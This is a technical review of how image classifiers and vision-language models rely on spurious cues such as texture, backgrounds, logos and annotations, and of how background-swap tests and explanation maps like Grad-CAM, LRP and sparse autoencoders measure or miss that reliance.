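A network can always follow texture in the conflict test, where texture and shape indicate different classes, and still classify correctly in the removal test when either one is removed. Suppose a network gives 3 points to the class that the texture indicates and 2 points to the class that the shape indicates, then picks the class with the most points. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network picks "elephant". For an ordinary cat picture, "cat" still wins with 2 points if a researcher removes the texture, or with 3 if the researcher removes the shape instead.

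The choice of test depends on what will happen to the cue once the model is deployed. The Waterbirds models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested did far better on plain grey backgrounds than on backgrounds that conflicted with the bird, so a developer who tested only with the backgrounds removed would have missed most of the problem.

The studies also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a fragment of a bottle as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call it local shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was broken, which fits the older claim that overall shape matters little to such networks.

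Finally, the edits in the removal test were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues report that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Smoothing may have caused a smaller loss partly because it was a weaker edit. Shuffling also creates artificial straight edges, and modern training often uses similar alterations, so some of the newer networks' advantage may come from familiarity. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They make a good case that the conflict test exaggerated the preference for texture, but their case that texture is unimportant is weaker.

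They also found that the cue a network relies on most depends on the task. ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images generally relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. For a label such as "farmland", texture may well be the core cue.

### Swapped backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to separate from objects than texture is from shape. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9, a test with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image, which was of the same class in one version and of a random class in another.

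The table shows five networks trained on ImageNet, in order of their ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The last column is the difference between the two pasted versions.

| ImageNet accuracy | Unaltered images | Background from same class | Background from random class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
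| 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

The same-class version controls for the damage that cutting and pasting does. The network in the third row lost 19.9 points with a misleading background, but it lost 13.9 points even when the pasted background suited the object. Only the remaining 6.0 points come from the background's class.

Xiao and colleagues also estimate that models trained on their nine classes need the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This estimate does not control for errors caused by the pasting itself, because it counts every image that a model classified correctly when whole and wrongly after pasting.

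An average over random backgrounds is a poor guide to the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's. A few insect backgrounds were especially misleading, causing the model to label up to 52% of non-insect objects as "insect". The backgrounds in both results were chosen deliberately, so the figures do not estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

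Removing the object, like swapping the background, does not isolate a single cue. Xiao and colleagues filled the box around each object with black or with repeated background, but the size of the box still hinted at what the object was. A model trained only on objects against black could not have learned background cues, yet it scored about 23% on these background-only images, compared with 11% for guessing.

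### Backgrounds that suit the object more or less well

ImageNet-9 treats all wrong classes alike, but a duck on a photograph of a goose's pond is a milder conflict than a duck on a television set. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the size of the conflict. An ImageNet classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between classes i and j is

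D = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ)/(|uᵢ| |uⱼ|),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are their lists of weights. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten networks, after putting the networks on a common scale. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object, and tested 35 models on about 954,000 of these images.

Every model became less accurate as the object's class became less similar to the background's original class. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the 25 most similar classes and the 25 least similar, with a mean fall of 14.5. All these images contain pasted objects, so the damage from pasting should largely cancel out. Objects on less similar backgrounds might still have been smaller or harder to recognise, but a mean fall of 9.9 points remained after the researchers adjusted for position, size, and the general difficulty of each background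 and cut-out.

On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy instead tended to rise with distance. These backgrounds more often showed rooms, roads and other human surroundings than nature, and Bersch and colleagues do not know why.

They also looked inside one vision transformer. In some of its mistakes, many individual patches indicated the correct object, but the token that summarises the image did not. The correct class was among the model's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. In such cases, the model encodes a core cue but fails to use it. But these mistakes became only slightly more common as distance grew, and most of the lost accuracy came from images in which few patches indicated the object at all.

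### Noise on the object or the background

Researchers can also cover part of an image with random noise, which avoids having to find a new background. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used masks that outline each object to add noise to only the object or only the background. They give examples in which noise on the background degraded the performance of highly accurate models much more than noise on the object did.

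The raw difference between the two accuracies is a poor way to compare models, because the largest possible difference depends on the model's average accuracy. A model that averages 95% over the two conditions can show a difference of at most 10 points, while one that averages 50% can show a difference of 100. A model that resists noise well would therefore appear to treat the object and the background alike. Moayeri and colleagues correct for this by normalising the difference, and call the result relative foreground sensitivity.

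Noise has its own confounds. Filling an object with noise hides its surface but can leave its outline visible, so a model that recognises the object by its shape might seem not to need the object. The object and background usually cover different shares of the image, so filling one with noise destroys more of the image than filling the other. Training images rarely contain such noise, so some errors may come from the unfamiliar noise rather than the loss of a cue.

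### Photographs sorted by background

Researchers can avoid editing problems by using photographs that already show the same kind of animal in different places. CounterAnimal (Wang et al., 2024) does this for 45 kinds of animal. Wang and colleagues created it in response to the good results of CLIP models on earlier tests. They argued that those tests were built around the spurious cues in ImageNet, and so make models trained on other images look better than they are, since these models may have learned other cues.

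CounterAnimal divides its photographs into an easy set and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found that a CLIP vision transformer misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. Because CounterAnimal selects backgrounds on which CLIP did badly, it will probably make CLIP look worse than models with different weaknesses, which is the opposite of the bias its makers criticised.

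Unedited photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the flamingos in the two sets stand in different poses. To find the cause of each error, they grouped the patches of an image into regions, blocked the model's access to one region at a time, and recorded how much the score for its answer fell. They called an error background-driven if the regions that mattered lay mostly outside the animal. Such errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set. They rose from 2.0% to 3.4% of all images, which would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy.

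This probably underestimates the effect of the background. Suppose a model usually relies partly on the surrounding forest to identify jaguars. If a jaguar appears somewhere else, the model may predict "cheetah" because of the spotted coat. The animal would then be the important region, even though the changed background caused the error. Only a test that puts the same jaguar back in a forest could detect this.

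### Redrawn backgrounds and smaller objects

Agarwal and colleagues built such a test, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then varied the object's size, viewpoint and orientation in each picture, which gave 396,000 images in all.

The same CLIP model was 23.8 points less accurate on the redrawn backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for three of the 33 classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others. COVAR has no equivalent of the same-class control in ImageNet-9, so part of the drop may come from damage done by the editing model.

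The comparisons within COVAR are more informative, because all the images in them are edited.

| Images | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| New background and object size | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy about as much as changing the object's size, but changing the size caused twice as many background-driven errors. When an object takes up less of the picture, the model has less of it to use and relies more on the surroundings. A developer whose test images show large, centred birds may therefore underestimate how much the model will rely on the background when birds are far away.

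### Cues found in a model's own mistakes

All these tests start from a cue that somebody already suspects. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead started from the mistakes of vision-language models, which combine an image backbone with a language model and answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o got 11,225 of about 56,000 benchmark questions wrong. The researchers asked it to pick out the mistakes that a spurious cue could explain, and 194 remained after people checked its suggestions.

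To test each suggested cue, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. For a question about the weather, for example, the images might show a sunny day with or without an umbrella. They kept a cue if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse on the images with the cue. They then tested 15 models on SpuriVerse, which consists of the 124 cues that passed.

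| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scored low on the original images partly because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. This selection affected the other models less, yet all 15 did worse than guessing. A model that could not tell the answers apart should score about as well as guessing, so the models probably favored the same wrong answers.

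The gap between the last two columns overstates the effect of the cues, because the two columns use different questions. The generated images without the cue would be a fairer comparison, but the researchers used them to select the patterns, so at least one model was guaranteed to show a large difference. The results are also for whole systems, so we can't determine from them how much of the failure comes from the image backbone.

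A warning in the prompt about spurious cues raised GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning worked better. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images for some patterns, its accuracy on original images for other patterns rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its overall performance fell by about 14%, which suggests the shortcuts had been helping it on ordinary questions.

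### Whether better backbones rely less on the background

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. They also tended to be better at predicting the class from the background alone, since a better network can recognise both objects and backgrounds. Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points from a misleading background, compared with 13 to 22 for networks trained only on images from the nine broad classes. This favours a widely pretrained backbone, but Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, and adding more images from the same classes hardly reduced it.

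Increasing model size helps less consistently. In Bersch and colleagues' experiments, a small vision transformer lost 14.2 points between well-suited and badly suited backgrounds, a medium one 8.8 and a large one 9.4. These figures are averages over distances taken from other networks, so no model was tested with its own distances. A ResNet-101 lost slightly more than the smaller ResNet-50. Patch width mattered as much as network size. The medium transformer lost 14.0 points with patches 32 pixels wide, compared with 8.8 at 16 pixels.

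COVAR gives similar results for backbones trained on captions. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 of them, including several versions of SigLIP 2. The table shows the results for redrawn backgrounds, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Backbone | Patch width (pixels) | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
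| CLIP type, large | 14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| CLIP type, huge | 14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| CLIP type, giant | 14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| SigLIP, base | 16 | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| SigLIP 2, base, highest resolution | 16 | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2, larger version | 14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |

The first three models were trained on the same collection of two billion captioned images. The largest made fewer errors overall than the smallest, but just as many background-driven errors. SigLIP 2 at the highest resolution was 7.4 points more accurate than the older SigLIP but made about the same number of background-driven errors. The larger SigLIP 2 model was more accurate than all three CLIP-type models but made more background-driven errors than any of them. In these comparisons, higher accuracy came mostly from fewer errors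 of other kinds.

In Agarwal and colleagues' results, four CLIP-type models of the same design and resolution, each trained on a different collection, had background-driven shares between 15.7% and 17.1%. This narrow range offers little support for their suggestion that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on the background.

None of these comparisons includes DINOv3 or a backbone released in 2026. The most recent backbone they include is SigLIP 2, and its results give no reason to assume that a newer model with a higher score will rely less on the background. To check a particular backbone, a developer can paste the objects from a few hundred test images onto backgrounds from the same class and from other classes, then compare the predictions for each object.

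## Explanation maps: looking for the cue inside the model

Most tests with altered images measure reliance on a cue that someone already suspects. An attribution map marks the regions that contributed to a prediction, so it could also reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of, such as a watermark. Maps have exposed real shortcuts this way, but experiments with planted cues show that people often miss a shortcut when they don't know what to look for.

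### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM is a common method for convolutional networks. Near its end, a ResNet-50 represents a picture of 224 × 224 pixels as 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 numbers. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each of 49 positions. Grad-CAM then takes five steps:

1. Pass the image through the network and record the grids and the score of the chosen class.
2. Calculate the gradient of that score for every number in every grid, which is how fast the score would change if the number rose slightly.
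3. Average the gradients within each grid k to get one weight, αₖ.
4. At each position, multiply each grid's number by its αₖ, add the results, and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the 7 × 7 result to the size of the image and display it as a heat map.

A ResNet-50 averages each grid into a single feature, which its last layer multiplies by a weight wₖ. Every gradient in grid k is therefore wₖ/49. Before the negative totals in step 4 become zero, all the totals add up to the class score minus the last layer's constant. Grad-CAM thus divides the score among 49 positions, but these are not 49 separate pieces of the picture. The network's layers mix in information from neighbouring positions, so the number at a position over the bird can also depend on the lake.

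### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the score back to the pixels. It treats the class score as the relevance of the output and passes it down one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. If unit j has activation aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to unit k in the next layer, its contribution is zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ, and its relevance is

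Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) Rₖ.

For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and two units below contributed 3 and 1 to it. They receive 6 and 2, and the total stays at 8.

Negative contributions can inflate the relevance scores. If the two units had contributed 3 and −2, the sum would be 1 and they would receive 24 and −16. Practical versions of LRP change the rule to prevent this, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator or by favouring positive contributions. Different versions can therefore give different maps for the same prediction.

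### Why attention weights do not measure reliance

Besides the mixing of information between tokens, another problem with using a vision transformer's attention weights as a map is that they leave out part of the calculation. An attention layer gives each token the sum of aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is the list of numbers that token i passes on. If a last layer with weights w used this sum directly, token i would add aᵢ(w·vᵢ) to the score. A token with an attention weight of 0.6 and a w·vᵢ of 0.1 would add 0.06, while one with an attention weight of 0.1 and a w·vᵢ of 3 would add 0.3, five times as much.

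Attention weights are also never negative and are the same for every class the model could predict, so they cannot show whether a patch counted for or against "duck".

### High relevance on the object despite a background shortcut

Researchers often summarise a map by the share of relevance that falls inside the object's mask, its outline in the image. A high share looks like evidence that the model uses the object.

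Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" when its score is positive and "landbird" when it is negative. For a duck on a lake, the bird adds 4 to the score and the lake adds 1, so 80% of the relevance lies inside the bird's mask. If the lake is replaced with a forest, the bird still adds 4 but the forest adds −5, so the score falls to −1 and the answer changes to "landbird".

The map divided the original score correctly when it gave the 80%. It did not reveal the reliance on the background because a map divides the score of one picture, while reliance depends on how the score changes between two pictures. A map of the forest picture for the answer "landbird" would have shown the problem, with 5 from the forest and −4 from the bird, but an ordinary test set has few such pictures.

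The share can also mislead in the other direction. If every background added 3, the background would have much of the relevance in every map, but swapping one background for another would change nothing.

An explanation map can completely miss the background's influence when a feature mixes two cues. Suppose a unit at the bird's position is active only when there are feathers there and water around them. Grad-CAM would place the unit's whole contribution on the bird, giving the bird a share of 100%, although removing the lake would switch the unit off. LRP might trace part of the relevance to the water, depending on the propagation rule.

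### Early discoveries with maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known early example. Explanation maps suggested that a classifier was recognizing horse photographs by a source tag in the corner of many of them. The researchers confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labeled "horse".

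Inspecting thousands of maps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search with a method called SpRAy. As *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes it, SpRAy shrinks the LRP maps and clusters them by pattern, and a person then looks for suspicious clusters.

### Explaining why two images look alike to a backbone

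These maps explain a class score, but a backbone pretrained without class labels has no such score until a developer adds a last layer. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues instead explain why a backbone gives two images similar features. They conclude that shortcuts are widespread in models pretrained without class labels. Their 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, gives the detailed results.

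BiLRP explains the similarity of two images, measured by multiplying each feature's value in one image by its value in the other and adding the products. It makes an LRP map of each feature for both images and multiplies the maps, which gives a score to every pair of regions, one from each image. For example, if a feature has the value 2 in one X-ray and 3 in another, and both values come entirely from printed text, the two text regions contribute 6 to the total similarity.

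Similarity matters for later tasks because some linear classifiers on a frozen backbone can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. If text makes two X-rays similar in the backbone's representation, a classifier can easily use that text. But BiLRP by itself only explains what the backbone encodes.

### Text on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. They combined X-rays from two sources to build a COVID-19 classifier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied only negative images, taken before the pandemic, while a public GitHub collection supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images from many places.

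A linear classifier on the frozen backbone reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images. Its overall false positive rate was 14%, but it classified every NIH image correctly and wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative GitHub images. On the GitHub images alone, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%.

BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive images to written annotations. LRP maps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations, and those that supported a negative answer were mostly in the upper right corner. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to treat NIH-style annotations as a sign of a negative image, so it often classified negative GitHub images without them as positive.

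The error rates fit this explanation but do not prove it, because images from the two sources also differ in other ways. Erasing the annotations and running the classifier again would be a more direct test. The 40% error rate is also imprecise. It represents 10 mistakes on only 25 negative GitHub images in the test set, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%. Tests of COVID-19 classifiers at other hospitals provide larger-scale evidence.

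### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Kauffmann and colleagues had stronger evidence that CLIP used a particular cue. They trained linear classifiers on four frozen ResNet-50 backbones to distinguish eight kinds of truck and, separately, 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. The researchers then added a similar logo to all 400 truck test images.

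For fish, the maps of all three backbones pretrained without class labels highlighted the person holding the fish. CLIP's maps centred on the face, while those of SimCLR and Barlow Twins centred on the body. The researchers measured accuracy separately on fish pictures with and without people.

| Backbone | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
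| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with ImageNet labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo test is direct evidence of reliance, since only the logo changed. CLIP had been the most accurate of the four on the original trucks, but it lost 4.5 points while the others lost less than one. Of its 78 mistakes on the altered images, about 43 were "garbage truck". (The preprint's supplement gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6% in its text but 85.0% in its tables.)

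The evidence from fish is weaker because the pictures with and without people show different fish in different settings. The maps for the network trained with labels highlighted the fish, yet its accuracy fell 4.3 points on pictures without people, more than that of Barlow Twins. So a fall in accuracy on one of these subsets does not by itself show that a model relied on people.

The researchers also tried to remove CLIP's response to text by deleting the grids in an early layer that responded most to it. With five grids removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% with the logo, so the accuracy loss from the logo almost disappeared. Removing 20 lowered both figures to 81.2%. This supports the map's explanation, because changing the part of the network it pointed to had the predicted effect.

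Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. Matching images with captions rewards CLIP for detecting text and faces. SimCLR and Barlow Twins match crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle often appears in both crops. These explanations are plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so comparing it with the others does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

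### A defect detector that depended on image resizing

The same study also shows that a map can miss a cue if it divides the image in the wrong way. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares the pixels of a new product photograph with those of photographs of faultless products. A large distance from the nearest matches indicates a defect. The detector did well on five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, with an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, and its maximum is 1.)

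Ordinary LRP maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. The researchers then divided the relevance by both position and spatial frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail. Much of the background relevance came from very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

To test whether this mattered, they changed how the software shrank the photographs. The original method kept one nearby pixel and ignored the rest, which leaves jagged fine detail. The new method smoothed the image first. The pictures were better, but the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and F1 fell to 0.80. Smoothing had removed fine detail that used to raise every product's score, so more defective products fell below the alarm threshold.

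Slightly blurring the detector's input solved most of the problem, with F1 at 0.94 under the old resizing and 0.93 under the new one. This detector has no pretrained backbone, but PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses features from one, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85. With the blur, it scored 0.97 and 0.96.

### Sanity checks for maps

These successes do not show how often maps miss a shortcut or suggest one that isn't there. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two basic checks. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, so it cannot learn anything useful about the classes. In both cases, the map should change substantially if it reflects what the original network learned.

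Some methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp and attractive maps, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) summarises the finding that saliency methods may give similar maps even after such changes. A map that mainly traces the edges in a picture can look like a good explanation of "bird" whatever the network has learned.

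In defence of the methods that failed, some similarity between maps is reasonable when only the upper layers are random. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the picture, and those signals tend to affect the output whatever the upper weights are. Passing the checks is also weak evidence, since a map of pure noise would pass if it changed with the weights. The checks can rule out some bad maps, but they can't show that a map reveals the cue a model relies on.

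### Planted cues that users do not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added three kinds of cue to training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers measured a model's reliance on a cue by adding it to images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of its predictions then switched to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

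They tested four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared maps using an index of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The table gives results for the hospital tag. Its first two columns of figures show how similar the maps of tagged images are to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Task and method | Spurious model compared with ideal | Normal model compared with ideal | Spurious compared with normal, no tag in image |
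|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knee, gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knee, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dog breed, gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dog breed, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

When an image contained the tag, the maps of spurious models highlighted it. But the maps of normal models highlighted it nearly as much, and slightly more when the method was gradients and the images were of dog breeds. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model relies on the tag when it actually ignores it. All the methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

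Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last column that a user could not detect the problem from maps of images without the tag. The Guided Backpropagation results clearly support this, since the maps were similar for both kinds of model. The plain gradient maps were only weakly similar, so for that method the conclusion holds only if the user has no normal model to compare with, as is usual.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each person looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested a method that shows the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends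 on a concept the user supplies.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are median ratings. Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less enthusiastic about the spurious model, but they did not reject it. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The study did not test Grad-CAM or LRP, so it is weaker evidence about those methods, but the problem of not knowing what to look for applies to them too.

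### Whether the information is in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the information even if people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity index, which they tested in a simulation with ideal maps and maps of random noise. On one of the three measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so a reader could not tell useful maps from useless ones.

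Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test. They planted a cue (a small square, a stripe or noise) in images of simple shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from an explanation map which kind of model it came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Planted cue | All images | Images from the cue's class, without the cue |
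|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 83.7% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 85.7% |

The last column is surprising because the maps revealed the model's reliance on the cue even though the cue is absent from these images. This contradicts the idea that maps of clean images cannot reveal a shortcut. But the classifier learned from the maps of 70 models that relied on the same cue and 70 that did not, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut has no such collection. The shapes are also much simpler than photographs or X-rays. The result justifies looking for better ways to read maps, and it does not conflict with the finding that people read them poorly.

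### Asking people to label features

One way to search for unknown cues is to examine a network's features one at a time, as Singla and Feizi did for Salient ImageNet in 2021. For each class, they took the features that contributed most to the prediction and showed people the images that activated each feature most strongly, with heat maps. People judged whether the highlighted part belonged to the object or to something else, such as the background. This method can find cues that nobody guessed in advance, but only if people recognise them from the examples.

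Neuhaus and colleagues added a stronger check in 2023. They also asked people to inspect feature patterns for each ImageNet class, but then collected real photographs that contained the suspected cue without the object, to test directly whether the cue was enough to produce the answer. Networks classified pictures of bird feeders with no bird as "hummingbird", for example. Because the researchers found these cues in ordinary ImageNet rather than planting them, they had no complete list of true shortcuts and could not tell how many the search had missed.

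### Sparse autoencoders

Single features are often hard to label because one feature can respond to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It approximates a backbone's features f as

f ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction and only a few of the z values are above zero for any one image patch. The set of directions, called the dictionary, is larger than the number of original features. If a last layer with weights w uses f, then direction i adds zᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score. A developer can list the directions that contribute most and ask what each one represents.

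In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can answer that question. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, representing each image patch with 38 of 3,840 or 7,680 directions. They chose the directions that mattered most for the models' ImageNet predictions. For each one, they showed people nine images that activated it strongly, with heat maps, and a synthetic image made to activate it.

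Some of the 377 participants then clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new picture. A score of 50 is chance. Others described the direction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The agreement column measures how similar their descriptions were.

| Backbone | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
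| Medium transformer, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood all four modern backbones less well than the similarly sized medium transformer trained with labels. They were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for location and agreement. Someone looking for a shortcut in DINOv2 could easily give a direction the wrong name and feel sure about it.

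Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between these scores and accuracy on ImageNet, but with only six models they could have missed a moderate one. Directions that were active in a small area were much easier to understand than diffuse ones. Backgrounds tend to be diffuse, so directions that respond to them may be harder to understand. The experiment has no planted cue, so it measures how well people understand directions, not whether they would find a shortcut.

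*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses synthetic images in which only one labelled attribute changes and checks whether the matching directions respond correctly. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse, and moderate sizes best balanced covering many attributes with responding selectively. The changes to the image are known, but they test only whether a direction represents an attribute.

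A direction with a clear meaning may also have no effect on the model's prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a coherent set of images that strongly activate a feature does not show that the feature influences predictions. One can check by setting the feature's activation zᵢ to zero and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Removing one patch at a time

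Other recent methods work with regions of the image. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the fact that a transformer can process an image with some of its patches missing. For each correctly classified image, they remove one of the 196 patch tokens, run the model again and record how much its confidence in the right class falls. Covering the patch instead would add an artificial grey or black square to the image.

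They then compare tokens inside and outside a box drawn around the object. One index divides the average fall outside the box by the average fall inside. Another uses the largest fall in each area instead, which suits small cues such as watermarks. A value above 1 indicates a spurious cue.

The average can hide a large background effect. Suppose the 40 tokens inside the box have an average fall of 0.005, and the 156 outside it have an average fall of 0.002. The index is 0.4, which looks safe, but the falls add up to 0.31 outside the box and only 0.20 inside.

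Redundant patches cause a more serious problem. If a lake covers 100 patches, removing any one of them leaves 99 others that show water, and the confidence may hardly change. Every background token could then score close to zero, even if removing the whole lake would change the model's answer. Because the index measures the effect of removing one token at a time, it is better suited to finding a small cue, such as a watermark, than one spread over many patches, such as a habitat.

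Kang and colleagues report that models with the same design but different training differ substantially in how much they rely on cues outside the bounding box. They also find ImageNet classes in which several models depended on watermarks or background artefacts. Those cues occur naturally in ImageNet, so the results do not give a rate of missed shortcuts.

### Sorting maps into groups

With SpRAy, a person must decide which clusters of maps show a shortcut. Achara and colleagues try to automate more of that decision by comparing the maps of three models: the model under audit, a model trained on the same task with images in which the suspected cue is roughly balanced across the labels, and a model trained to predict the cue itself.

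For each image, the method divides the three maps into a grid and ranks the regions by relevance. It then adjusts the audited model's and the cue model's rankings to remove whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain. If what remains of the two rankings is correlated, the audited model probably emphasises the same regions as the cue model. Finally, it groups images with similar patterns, because a shortcut may appear in different places in different images.

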